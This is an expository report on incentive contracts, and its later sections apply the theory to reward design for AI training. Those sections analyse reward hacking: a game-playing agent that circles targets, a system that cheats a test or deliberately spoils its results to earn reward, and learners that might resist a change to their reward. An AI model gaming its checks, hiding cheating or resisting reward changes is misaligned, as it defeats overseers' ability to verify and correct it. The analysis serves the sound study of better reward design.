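The averages must also be right. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) warn that a worst-case guarantee can collapse if the truth lies just outside the set of possibilities it covers. In their simplest example, a seller knows only the median of what a buyer might be willing to pay. Her best guarantee comes from pricing at the median, since the buyer then accepts at least half the time. If the true median is a cent lower, the buyer may never accept. They re-examine published worst-case models of selling, persuasion, delegation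 and moral hazard, and find that many of the guarantees have this weakness. The recommended rule is often simple because it fits one extreme scenario exactly. They suggest enlarging the set to include everything close to it and finding the best rule for the larger set.

A linear contract that relies on known averages can fail in the same way. In the sales example, a commission of one third makes $2,000 of effort just worthwhile. If high effort brings in $12,900 on average instead of $13,000, the salesperson slacks and the company gets $4,667 instead of about $8,600. Linear pay makes the exact shape of the distribution irrelevant, but the commission still needs a safety margin in case the averages are slightly off.

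Carroll's guarantee is less sensitive because its formula changes smoothly with R and c. If the known action produces 3.9 instead of 4, a share of one half still guarantees the principal 0.95. The share that gives the best guarantee leaves the agent with a surplus from the known action, so small errors in R or c don't make that action unprofitable for the agent.

### When one measure has to cover several tasks

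So far the principal has paid for the output she values. But many employers can measure only part of what they want, and in 1991 Holmström and Milgrom showed how a simple reward for that part can draw the agent's effort away from the rest.

Suppose a salesperson affects both the quantity sold and the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly, but it learns about its reputation only through scattered complaints. If the two tasks did not compete for the salesperson's time, the firm could set each reward separately and pay him the full value of every sale. But when they do compete, time spent on sales makes looking after customers more of a burden. The firm can then encourage care for its reputation by rewarding good feedback, which makes his pay vary with the noise in that measure, or by lowering the commission on sales, so that he gives up less income when he spends time on customers.

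In the extreme case, the salesperson cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them. He will put all his time into whichever task pays more, so a firm that needs both tasks must reward them equally. If the firm cannot measure reputation at all, it should pay no commission on sales, even though it can measure sales perfectly. A salesperson who does not mind a reasonable amount of work will still do some for a flat wage, and he will divide it as the firm asks.

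Sometimes the agent can raise the measure without producing anything of value. Suppose the measure is the sum of useful effort and manipulation, and each costs the agent half its square. If he receives a share α of the measure, he supplies α units of each. The useful effort is worth α and the two together cost α², so the surplus is α − α², which is largest when α is one half. If the principal passes on the full value of the measure by setting α to 1, the surplus is zero, because the useful effort is worth 1 but costs one half, and the manipulation costs another half.

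Holmström's examples include the bank Wells Fargo, which set its branch managers tight targets for selling additional products and checked their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where the authorities judged schools by test scores, investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined.

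Linear pay doesn't protect the principal if the agent can raise the measure without raising its value to her, because Carroll's guarantee depends on her gaining whenever he does. Zuo extends the known-averages theorem to several tasks, and the best contract then pays a separate rate for each measure. But the principal must have a measure for every task and know how each measure's average responds to effort. If an important task has no measure, a flat wage can serve her better than a commission on the tasks she can measure.

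## Measuring what the simpler rule costs

When output does measure what the principal wants, she can calculate what a simpler contract costs her by finding the best contract of each kind and comparing her profits. In a small problem this takes a few lines of arithmetic. For larger problems, theorems give upper bounds on her loss. Economists have also estimated the loss from real pay packages and tested whether workers notice the details of complicated ones.

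### The six-outcome example

Dütting and colleagues published the optimal payoff for their six-outcome example. The other payoffs in this table were calculated for this report from the example's probabilities and costs.

| Contract | Action taken | Average pay | Principal's payoff | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, non-monotone | 3 | 2.036 | 2.951 | – |
| Bonus of 2.2 for any outcome of at least 5 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.888 | 2% |
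| Debt of 2.35 | 3 | 2.638 | 2.35 | 20% |
| 67 per cent of any output above 1 | 3 | 2.681 | 2.307 | 22% |
| Best linear contract, which pays nothing | 1 | 0 | 2.013 | 32% |

The bonus works because only action 4 always produces at least 5. A payment of 2.2 just covers that action's cost, and the agent would lose 0.45 by taking action 2 and 0.625 by taking action 3. No monotone contract earns the principal more, because the bonus already gives her all the surplus from action 4, and action 2 creates a surplus of only 2.5. The best monotone contract for action 3 pays 2.22 for an outcome of 4.9 and 2.76 for anything better, which leaves her 2.43.

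Under the linear contract, the agent won't leave action 1 until his share reaches 67 per cent. He then takes action 3, but the principal keeps only 1.63, so she is better off paying nothing. The linear contract does badly partly because it pays a share of the first unit of output, which every action produces anyway.

Paying 8.8 when the outcome is 5.2 earns the principal exactly as much as the bonus does, but the bonus is much less fragile because its only payment is a quarter of the size. If she has assigned one per cent of each action's probability to the wrong outcomes, the agent's preference between two actions can shift by up to 0.044 under the bonus and up to 0.079 under the optimal contract.

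A safety margin also reduces the principal's payoff less under the bonus, which becomes the more profitable contract once the margin exceeds about 0.058. To withstand the one per cent error, the principal needs a margin of about 0.075 with the non-monotone contract and 0.045 with the bonus. Her payoff is then higher with the bonus, at 2.84 compared with 2.79.

The percentage losses are similar for the second product line. If the salesperson is risk-neutral, the best contract pays $6,667 for a fair month and nothing for a good one, and the company earns $8,000. A monotone contract that pays $5,000 for any month that is fair or better earns the company $7,500, which is 6 per cent less, and a 40 per cent commission earns it $7,200, which is 10 per cent less. The company could earn $7,000 by paying nothing, so the best contract adds $1,000. The monotone contract loses half of that gain, and the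 commission loses four-fifths.

### How bad a linear contract can be

Dütting and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the optimal contract's profit by the best linear contract's profit. A ratio of 2 means that the principal earns half as much with the best linear contract. They prove that the ratio never exceeds the number of actions, n.

The proof uses a graph that also appears in *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025). If an action produces R on average and costs the agent c, a share α gives him αR − c on average. Plotted against α, this is a line with intercept −c and slope R. The agent takes the action whose line is highest at his share, so his payoff follows the top edge of all the lines, called their upper envelope. As his share rises, he moves to steeper lines, which represent more productive actions.

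The principal keeps (1 − α)R, so for any action on the envelope she wants the lowest share at which the agent will take it. That share is where the action's line crosses the previous one. The agent is indifferent between the two actions there, so the principal receives the whole increase in surplus from the switch. This increase can't exceed her total payoff at that share.

The surplus from the first action plus these increases equals the largest surplus that any action can create. That surplus is therefore at most the sum of her payoffs at the crossing points. With N actions on the envelope, it is at most N times the best of those payoffs. No contract can earn her more than the largest surplus, so the best linear contract earns her at least 1/N of what the optimal contract would.

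In the six-outcome example, the lines for actions 1, 2 and 3 all cross at a share of 67 per cent, and the agent would need a share of 200 per cent to choose action 4. The agent therefore switches straight from action 1 to action 3, so N is 2. The actual loss factor is 1.47.

The bound of n is nearly attainable. Dütting and colleagues prove this with an example in which each action produces one known output, many times larger than the previous action's. The next table shows a version with four actions, where output grows tenfold at each step.

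| Action | Output | Cost | Surplus | Share needed | Principal's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

The agent's effort costs him almost as much as the extra output is worth, so he needs nearly all of that output as pay. The principal therefore earns at most 1 from any fixed-share contract. Because output reveals the action here, she could instead earn 3.7 by paying 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. If output grew by a larger factor at each step, the loss factor would approach 4. The better contract is also monotone, so the loss comes entirely from requiring a fixed share.

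This example depends on outputs that differ a thousandfold, and a smaller range limits the loss. Dütting and colleagues sort the actions into groups whose average outputs lie within a factor of two of each other, and prove that the loss factor is at most twice the number of groups. If the most productive action yields less than eight times as much as the least productive one, there are at most three groups and the factor is at most 6, even with a million actions. Grouping the actions by cost gives a similar limit of four times the number of groups. Both limits grow only with the logarithm of the range. A linear contract can therefore be far from optimal only if there are many actions and both their outputs and their costs vary enormously. Few models economists commonly use have all these features.

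### Few outcomes, large losses

Limiting the number of outcomes doesn't help in the same way. If a project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing, a linear contract can do as well as the optimal one, because any bonus for success is a share of what success is worth. With three outcomes, the loss factor can be arbitrarily large.

To show this, Dütting and colleagues keep the average outputs and costs of the bad case but let each action produce either nothing or the largest output, with different probabilities. They then add a third outcome, slightly better than the other two, which only the most costly action can produce, with a tiny probability δ. The optimal contract pays only for this rare outcome, with a prize equal to the cost of the action divided by δ. With four actions and δ at one in a thousand, the prize is about 996,000 for an output of roughly 1,001. Adding more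 actions makes the loss from linear pay grow without limit, but that loss is measured against an optimal contract as fragile as Mirrlees's penalties.

Monotone contracts can do almost as badly, with a loss factor that approaches n − 1. The example that proves this is a more extreme version of the six-outcome contract. The principal wants an action that occasionally produces the second-best outcome, and the optimal contract pays a huge prize for that outcome alone. A slightly more costly action always produces the best outcome but creates almost no surplus. A monotone contract has to pay at least as much for the best outcome as for the second-best, so a huge prize would lead the agent to take the more costly action. The principal must therefore pay nearly the same for all the good outcomes, and she gets a payoff of about 1, as she would under a linear contract.

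Both examples satisfy the MLRC, so a principal can't rule out large losses by checking that condition. She avoids a large loss in the six-outcome example because action 4, which tempts the agent, creates a surplus only 0.1 smaller than that of action 3, the one she wants. She can therefore let the agent take action 4.

### When the agent's costs are uncertain

The bad cases also depend on the principal knowing the agent's costs almost exactly. In the version with four actions, a cost increase of 0.4 per cent would wipe out the surplus from action 4. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023) study a principal who is unsure of the agent's costs. Each action takes a known amount of effort, but only the agent knows what a unit of effort costs him. The principal knows the distribution of this unit cost and may offer a menu of contracts for the agent to choose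 from.

An agent who has a unit cost of c and receives a share α of the output makes the same choice as an agent who has a unit cost of c/α and keeps all the output. If the share is one half, an agent with a unit cost of 3 produces as much as an agent with a unit cost of 6 who keeps everything. The principal keeps half of this output, and the full output is at least as large as the surplus that the higher-cost agent could create. Alon and colleagues match lower-cost agents with higher-cost ones in this way to show that the principal's profit is a good part of the possible surplus, unless most of that surplus comes from the agents with the very lowest costs.

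Let q be the probability that the agent's unit cost is below some level c, and let η be the fraction of the maximum surplus that comes from agents with unit costs above c/α. The principal then earns at least

(1 − α)·η·q

of the maximum surplus by offering the share α. The number of actions doesn't appear in this expression, whereas with known costs the worst-case loss grows in proportion to it.

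Some cost distributions allow a more definite guarantee. If higher unit costs are never more likely than lower ones, and costs start at zero, some linear contract earns at least a quarter of the maximum surplus. If costs start above zero, the guarantee is one ninth, provided that agents whose costs are at most three times the minimum account for no more than a third of the surplus. These fractions are low partly because they are measured against the whole surplus, which even the optimal contract may not capture. Alon and colleagues caution against taking the constants too literally.

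A linear contract is exactly optimal if agents' unit costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level high enough that the most expensive agents are not worth motivating. To motivate an agent with a higher unit cost, the principal must also leave more profit to agents with lower costs, who could imitate him. Under this distribution, that makes an agent with a unit cost of c as expensive to her as one with a known cost of 2c. She therefore wants each agent to act as if his costs were twice as high, and a share of one half makes him do so.

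A wide range of possible costs doesn't guarantee that a linear contract does well. Suppose unit costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, but the task is worth doing only for an agent whose cost is barely above 1. The principal can then ignore everyone else, and her problem is nearly the same as if she knew the agent's cost. The linear contract can again fall short of the optimal one by a factor that grows with the number of actions. The theorem also covers only uncertainty about the agent's cost. Castiglioni and colleagues proved in 2021 that when the agent's probabilities of success are private as well, the loss can grow with the number of possible types of agent, even if each has only two actions.

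Alon and colleagues show that when costs are uncertain, the principal may need a menu with about as many contracts as there are types of agent to maximise her profit, and that this maximum profit can fall when the distribution shifts towards lower costs.

### Estimates from executive pay

These theorems cover risk-neutral agents and worst cases. In *Lower Salaries and No Options?*, Dittmann and Maug (2007) estimated what different kinds of contract would cost for risk-averse agents with realistic wealth and pay. They studied 598 chief executives of American companies, assuming lognormally distributed share prices and constant relative risk aversion. For each executive, they calculated the incentives and utility that the existing contract provided, then searched for the cheapest contract that would provide the same amount of each. This method doesn't require estimating how much executives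 dislike effort or how much their effort produces.

With a relative risk aversion of 3, the average costs for each $100 of existing pay were as follows.

| Form of contract | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Existing contract | $100 |
| Salary, shares and options, with no negative option holdings | $80 |
| Salary, shares and one option that the executive may hold or owe | $64 |
| The same with two options | $61 |
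| Any function of the share price | $55 |

In the second row, almost no executive gets any options, so the contract is a straight line of salary and shares. It saves an average of $12.3 million per executive, though the median saving is only $2.4 million. It still costs nearly 50% more than the unrestricted optimum. Allowing the line to bend once removes nearly two-thirds of this difference. An executive who owes an option gives up some or all of the gains above a certain share price, so the line is flatter above that price.

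The unrestricted optimal contract curves in the same direction, with severe penalties for bad results and little extra pay for good ones. If the share price ends one standard deviation above its expected level, the executive's wealth rises by 5.9 per cent, compared with 107 per cent under the existing contract. At low levels of risk aversion, the executive loses more than 99 per cent of his wealth if the price ends four standard deviations below its expected level, a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Some of the saving therefore depends on penalties that few companies could enforce.

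The optimum also makes executives much more cautious. If the volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point, for example from 30 to 31 per cent, the executive's utility falls by 2.5 per cent under the existing contract, 3.0 per cent under salary and shares, and 18.4 per cent under the unrestricted optimum. An executive with the unrestricted contract might well turn down a profitable but risky project, and the calculated saving does not include the profit lost this way. Dittmann and Maug consider salary and shares the most realistic alternative to existing pay. Even this would be hard to introduce, because 47 per cent of the executives would receive no salary and would have to buy shares with their own savings.

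The saving of 20 per cent is only as reliable as the model behind it. Dittmann and Maug conclude that the standard model can't explain the contracts companies actually use, which may mean that executive pay is inefficient or that the model leaves out something important. The model's recommendations can also depend on the assumed distribution of share prices. If relative risk aversion is 0.5 and share prices follow a gamma distribution instead of a lognormal one, every executive should hold a significant number of options. At higher levels of risk aversion, the two distributions give similar answers. A later summary, Review of Finance's *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, also warns that the answer depends critically on the model.

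### Incentives that workers don't notice

All these comparisons assume that the agent understands his contract and responds to every part of it. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, tested this assumption in a warehouse where workers collect goods for online orders. The company paid a bonus based on each worker's speed relative to a target. It wanted to update the targets using workers' recent speeds, which creates a ratchet effect. A worker who speeds up today faces a tougher target later, so he can earn more overall by slowing down.

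The main experiment randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. Both groups had the same fixed targets in their fourth to sixth weeks. The 631 workers in the treatment group knew that their targets for the following three weeks would be the average of their own current speed and the speed of experienced workers. The control group knew that its next targets would not depend on its current speed.

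Abeler and colleagues estimated that fully rational workers in the treatment group would reduce their effort by at least 5.5 per cent. The actual reduction was 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 1.2 per cent to an increase of 1.0 per cent. Effort had risen by about 12.5 per cent when the company first introduced bonuses with fixed targets, so these workers did respond to money. In a second experiment, 1,447 workers had up to ten months to learn how the targets worked, and the reduction was still only 1.0 per cent.

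An online experiment with the same workforce showed that complexity was a large part of the reason. Some workers faced the warehouse scheme and others a simpler one with the same kind of harmful incentive. The simpler version stated the financial consequences directly, made the calculation easier and removed distracting variation in the targets. Asked for the best way to work, 44 per cent of workers with the simple scheme mentioned the incentive to hold back, compared with 19 per cent of those with the complex one. Workers with the simple scheme also responded more strongly to the incentive. Under both schemes, workers with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to look past an obvious but wrong answer, were less likely to notice the incentive.

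Complexity helped the company in this case because it hid an incentive to work less. Abeler and colleagues calculate that it increased both total surplus and profit, and that workers may have gained too. A non-monotone contract, by contrast, works as intended only if the agent notices its odd features.

In the six-outcome example, suppose the agent overlooks that an outcome of 5.2 pays nothing and assumes it pays as much as 5.1. He then expects a net gain of 0.55 from action 4 and only 0.04 from action 3, so he takes action 4. The principal earns 2.851, less than the 2.888 she would get from the simple bonus. If every other agent reads the contract correctly and takes action 3, the principal earns more on average from the non-monotone contract than from the bonus only if fewer than about 64 per cent of agents make this mistake.

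## Applying the theory to rewards for learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives numerical rewards to a computer system's behaviour, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The designer resembles a principal, the system an agent and the reward rule a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this comparison and treats a badly specified reward as an incomplete contract. Results about contracts apply to rewards only if their assumptions also hold for rewards, and most of those assumptions fail in ordinary training.

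### When reward costs nothing

| | Hidden-action contract | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Costs the principal money | Costs the designer nothing |
| Outside option | The agent can refuse the job | The system cannot refuse training |
| Floor on payments | Usually zero | None, since rewards can be negative |
| Attitude to risk | Often risk-averse | Training maximises average reward |
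| Preferences | The agent has his own | The reward rule supplies them |
| What the payer sees | Only the outcome | Often the behaviour too, though she may be unable to judge it |

The odd contracts computed so far all save the principal money, either by leaving the agent less rent or by exposing him to less risk. A designer whose rewards are free has no such reason to distort them. She can reward the outcome at its full value, which is equivalent to selling the project to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise compare selling a firm to its agent with giving a robot the true human utility function. Unlike an employee, who may be unable to afford the project, a system needs no money to receive a reward function.

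Suppose a system chooses among the four actions of the six-outcome example, and the costs are computing expenses that training already deducts from its reward. If the designer adds the outcome as a reward, the system's average payoffs from actions 1 to 4 are 2.013, 2.5, 2.988 and 2.888. Action 3 gives the highest payoff, 0.1 above the next best, and also creates the most surplus. The optimal contract, by contrast, left the agent indifferent among all four actions and paid nothing for the best outcome.

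The claim that free reward removes the need for strange rules is an inference from the model, not a published theorem. It is consistent with the contrast between contracts and reward shaping that Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues draw in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that reward shaping, the practice of adjusting a learning system's rewards, typically assumes central control over training and ignores the cost of intervening. The inference fails if the designer must make real payments, if the system can't find the behaviour that earns the most, or if the designer can't measure what she wants.

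### Paying for AI work

Companies that sell text from language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Customers can't see which model produced the text, so a seller can profit by using a cheaper one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose that an automated evaluator score each response and that the customer pay according to the score. This is a hidden-action problem with limited liability, in which the seller's action is its choice of model.

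The customer can learn from past tests how often each model gets each score, but she may know only that the best model costs at most b more per response than any other. Suppose the task is to write code that passes or fails a test. If the best model passes with probability p and the next best with probability q, she must pay at least b/(p − q) for a pass. The payment therefore depends on the gap between the pass rates, not on how hard the task is. Saig and colleagues calculated payments for two sets of programming problems, using three versions of a 2023 model. The easier set required higher payments because the versions' pass rates were closer together. Allowing for uncertain costs raised the payment by about 15 per cent on both sets.

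With more than two scores, the cheapest contract is a statistical test of whether the best model wrote the response. Let TP be the probability that the best model passes the test, and FP the highest probability that a cheaper one does. A payment B for passing gives enough incentive if B·(TP − FP) = b, so average pay is

B·TP = b/(1 − FP/TP).

The customer minimises her expected payment by choosing the test with the lowest ratio of false positives to true positives (FP/TP). Under the monotone likelihood ratio condition (MLRC), she pays only for high scores. Without it, the best test may require her to pay more for a middling score than for a better one, or to pay at random.

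Saig and colleagues also studied conversations that another model had scored from 1 to 10. Among monotone contracts that allow for uncertain costs, the one with the lowest average pay rewards only the top score. It costs $4.82 per million tokens on average and pays at most $12.20. The contract with the smallest maximum payment gives nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for scores in between and extra for the top score. It costs $5.48 on average but never pays more than $6.63, so an error in a score's probability does less damage. Non-monotone contracts would be cheaper than either.

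Ivanov and colleagues study contracts between AI agents that interact over many steps. At each step the principal offers a contract, the agent acts, and the outcome determines the payment and the situation at the next step. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best responses to the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given those responses. For T steps, the algorithm needs at most T + 1 rounds, because each round settles one more step, starting with the last.

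The solution excludes threats the principal would not want to carry out. In one of their examples, one action takes 0.8 units of effort and succeeds with probability 0.9, another takes none and succeeds with probability 0.1, and success is worth 14/9. Paying 1 for success leaves the principal 0.5 per step, or 1 over two steps. If she could commit to paying nothing at the second step after a failure at the first, the agent would accept 0.9 for the first success, and she would earn about 1.06. But after a failure, she would rather pay again.

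Learned contracts also need safety margins. Ivanov and colleagues add them as small extra payments, which they call nudging. Even without nudging, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimal payoff in randomly generated games, although they recommended the optimal action in only about 90 per cent of situations.

Another test of contracts used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coloured coins on a grid. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and any other coin 0.2, so their combined reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. Without contracts, the agents didn't cooperate. The learned contracts raised the combined reward to the cooperative level and paid out just over 30 per cent of it. A simpler rule with the same budget, which gave the agents a constant share of the combined reward, did much worse because it overpaid in some situations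 and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the learned contracts needed a form of nudging to work well.

### Paying an agent that learns from experience

An agent may learn from past payoffs instead of calculating its best response to each contract. Over time, a no-regret learner earns almost as much on average as it would have by always taking the single action that turned out best. Many simple no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that a principal can exploit a mean-based agent by paying well for a while and then stopping.

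In one example, success is worth 1. Full effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and idling costs nothing and never succeeds. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 per round.

Suppose instead that the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for success during the first half of T rounds. The agent makes full effort and gets about 1/6 per round after costs, while the principal keeps about 1/3. When she stops paying, full and moderate effort each have a total past payoff of about T/12, and idling has zero. Each unpaid round lowers the total for full effort by 1/2 and the total for moderate effort by 1/6. The agent therefore switches to moderate effort, whose total stays above zero until the last round. The principal gets these successes free. Over all T rounds, the agent ends up with about nothing, while the principal averages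 5/12 per round, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that some contract of this form is optimal against a mean-based learner if the principal only uses linear contracts or only scales a single contract up and down. If she can change the payments for different outcomes independently, another pattern may earn her more. In some problems, the free-fall contract leaves both parties better off than the best fixed contract does.

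The principal must know when the relationship will end, because her advantage shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. She gains nothing against a no-swap-regret learner, which could not have done noticeably better by switching from one action to another every time it chose the first. Ordinary training offers no similar gain, because rewards are free to the designer and withholding them saves nothing.

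### When the learner has limits

A system may fail to find the best behaviour even when its reward matches the designer's goal exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore separate the reward that guides learning from the measure that judges the result. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states the designer's choice as

R* = arg max E[U(h) | the system learns from reward R],

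where h is the history of what the system does, U(h) is its value to the designer, and the maximum covers a chosen set of reward functions. If that set includes the designer's own objective, the best reward can't do worse than the objective, though it may look quite different.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal that had to find food and water on a grid. Only eating counted towards its success, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 was a penalty for thirst, even though thirst wasn't part of the objective. Every reward function that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, but much larger penalties made the animal spend too much time drinking.

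The same reward function gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, which looks perverse. The animal was so rarely fed that Singh and colleagues left these states out of their analysis of the thirst penalty. Like a payment for a very rare outcome, an odd number in a computed reward may have little effect on behaviour.

The best reward sometimes ranks outcomes differently from how the designer does. In Sorg's main example, a fish is worth 1 and a worm 0.04, but fishing is hard to learn because the system must carry a worm to the fish without eating it. The best rewards made the system live almost entirely on worms when it had 25,000 steps or fewer, and made it fish when it had 26,000 or more.

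*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how the best reward depends on the learner's weaknesses. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for worms it could see only at its own location.

| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.000009 |
| Random movement | 0.006 |
| Best reward found | 0.075 |
| Remembers where it has looked, and plans accordingly | 0.115 |

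The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and only 0.147 to eating. This reward made the bird keep exploring, which partly compensated for its poor memory.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worms but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Special rewards helped most at intermediate planning depths and not at all once the bird could look eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit always disappears as a learner's limitations shrink to nothing. If they are right, a reward tuned to one system may be unnecessary for a more capable successor.

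These rewards are strange because of the learner's limits, not because the designer wants to save on payments. They also need not be fragile. In two further environments, Sorg and colleagues rounded the best weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for visiting places that the bird predicted badly, and 0.05 for trying unfamiliar actions. The rounded reward did almost exactly as well as the best one in both.

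### When the designer rewards a proxy

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by circling a group of targets, and never finished the race. They argue that such errors are a routine part of reward design, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, finding the right reward for each one takes a lot of work, and current methods can't teach some goals. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

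An employment contract has gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. A worker who earns a fee for each box he carries across a room will walk around a vase because he expects to be blamed or billed if he breaks it. A robot with the same reward has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on such outside norms as well as a better reward function.

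A designer who has only a proxy may need a non-monotone reward even if rewards are free. Suppose she sees only whether a system's work scores low, high or perfect on a test, and the system can idle, work honestly or cheat. The costs of these actions could be penalties for computing time.

| | Low | High | Perfect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
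| Cheating | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Let the rewards for the three scores be r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₃, so that a better score never earns less. Switching from honest work to cheating changes the average reward by

0.1·(r₂ − r₁) + 0.7·(r₃ − r₂).

Neither term can be negative, and cheating also costs 0.5 less. Under every monotone reward, cheating therefore gives the system a net payoff at least 0.5 higher than honest work does.

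A reward of 2 for a high score and nothing for any other score induces honest work. A perfect score earns nothing because it is eight times as likely under cheating as under honest work. After costs, the system gets 0.4 from honest work, the same as from idling, and −0.3 from cheating, so it is willing to work honestly. Because the designer gives up nothing by raising the reward, it can be set much higher to add a large safety margin. With a reward of 20, the system gets 13 from honest work, 4 from idling and 1.5 from cheating.

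This reward fails if the system can spoil its own results. A cheating system that turns every perfect score into a high one, perhaps by adding a deliberate mistake, gets a high score nine times out of ten. With a reward of 2, it earns 1.3 after costs if the mistakes cost nothing. It could also spoil just enough results to match the scores of honest work exactly, at half the cost of working honestly. In that case, no reward based on the score alone could make it work honestly.

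The designer needs a second signal, such as an inspection. Suppose she rewards high and perfect scores equally but withholds the reward when an inspection finds cheating. With a reward of 2, the system does best by working honestly if she catches at least 39 per cent of cheats. With a reward of 20, she needs to catch only 14 per cent. The reward rule is monotone again for work that passes inspection, so the system no longer gains by spoiling its results. If she can't detect cheating, it may be better not to reward the score at all, as with the unmeasured tasks discussed earlier.

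Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider more strategic systems that might resist a change to their reward function. The designer might then have to "buy out" such a system by making the new reward at least as attractive to it as the old one. This would restore something like a participation constraint, with the original reward as the system's outside option.

### Reward design as a two-level problem

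A designer who wants to compute a reward rule faces the same mathematical structure as a principal. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes it as a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. The designer chooses the parameters x of the reward function so as to

- minimise f(x, π*(x)),
- where π*(x) is the policy that maximises the learner's value under reward x.

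A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and f is the designer's loss. The condition on π*(x) corresponds to the incentive constraint. Ivanov and colleagues note that both levels in bilevel reward shaping usually serve the same task, whereas a principal and an agent may have conflicting aims.

The first-order approach replaces the learner's full problem with the condition that no small change of policy helps the learner. *Optimality conditions for bilevel programs via Moreau envelope reformulation* (2023) gives conditions under which the two problems are equivalent. The learner's problem must be convex in a suitable sense, so that every local optimum is global, and its constraints must meet a regularity condition. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) starts from Mirrlees's counterexample and states that the two usually differ when the learner's problem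 is not convex. A reward that makes honest work better than any similar policy may therefore still make a very different policy, one that cheats, more rewarding.

But a learner may not find that distant behaviour. In Mirrlees's example, a rational agent chooses the higher of the two local maxima, while a learner that starts near a = 1 and improves only by small steps stays at the lower one. The first-order solution predicts the learner's behaviour correctly until wider exploration leads it to the higher maximum. A designer can check for this danger by training the system from several starting points and searching for high rewards far from the intended behaviour.

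The alternative, which keeps the full incentive constraint, is to require that the learner's value equal the highest value it could achieve under the same reward. This is difficult because, as *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) explains, the highest achievable value is generally not a smooth function of the reward, and the designer has no explicit formula for it.

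Many methods smooth the learner's response instead. A soft policy gives every action some probability, and in a single decision that probability is proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ sets the amount of randomness. Small changes in reward then cause small changes in behaviour, but the principal loses when actions tie. All four actions tie under the optimal six-outcome contract, so a soft learner would choose each a quarter of the time, and the principal would earn about 2.56 rather than 2.951. A safety margin of 5τ would raise the probability of the intended action to 98 per cent.

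The designer can also choose the reward that works best given how a particular learning algorithm responds to it, as in the optimal reward problem. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) proposed an early method of this kind, which improves the reward while the system is running. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) studies learners that must also obey constraints. Such a learner may have several optimal policies, and its response may change abruptly with the reward, so the usual gradient formulas fail. The paper defines the designer's loss as the average loss from the policies that a fixed training algorithm returns. To estimate how this loss changes with the reward, it adds zero-mean noise to the rewards and constraint values during training.

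Their method is guaranteed only to find an approximately stationary reward, meaning one that small changes would barely improve. A very different reward might be much better. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves a stationarity bound. Even this guarantee can require a lot of data. In Saxena and Aggarwal's bound, halving the permitted error in the learner's training multiplies the number of samples by about 64, and halving the error in the designer's stationarity condition multiplies it by about four.

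## Judging whether simple, readable reward rules work better in training

Designers seldom solve the two-level problem. More often, they write a reward rule by hand and adjust it after seeing what training produces. A simple rule seems the natural choice. "Simple" can mean that the rule has few parameters, that people can read it, that it never lowers the reward when the measured result improves, or that it is hard to exploit, and a rule can have some of these properties without the others.

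| Reward rule | Few parameters | Readable | Monotone in the measured result | A way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on a fixed set of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Write a program that works only on those tests |
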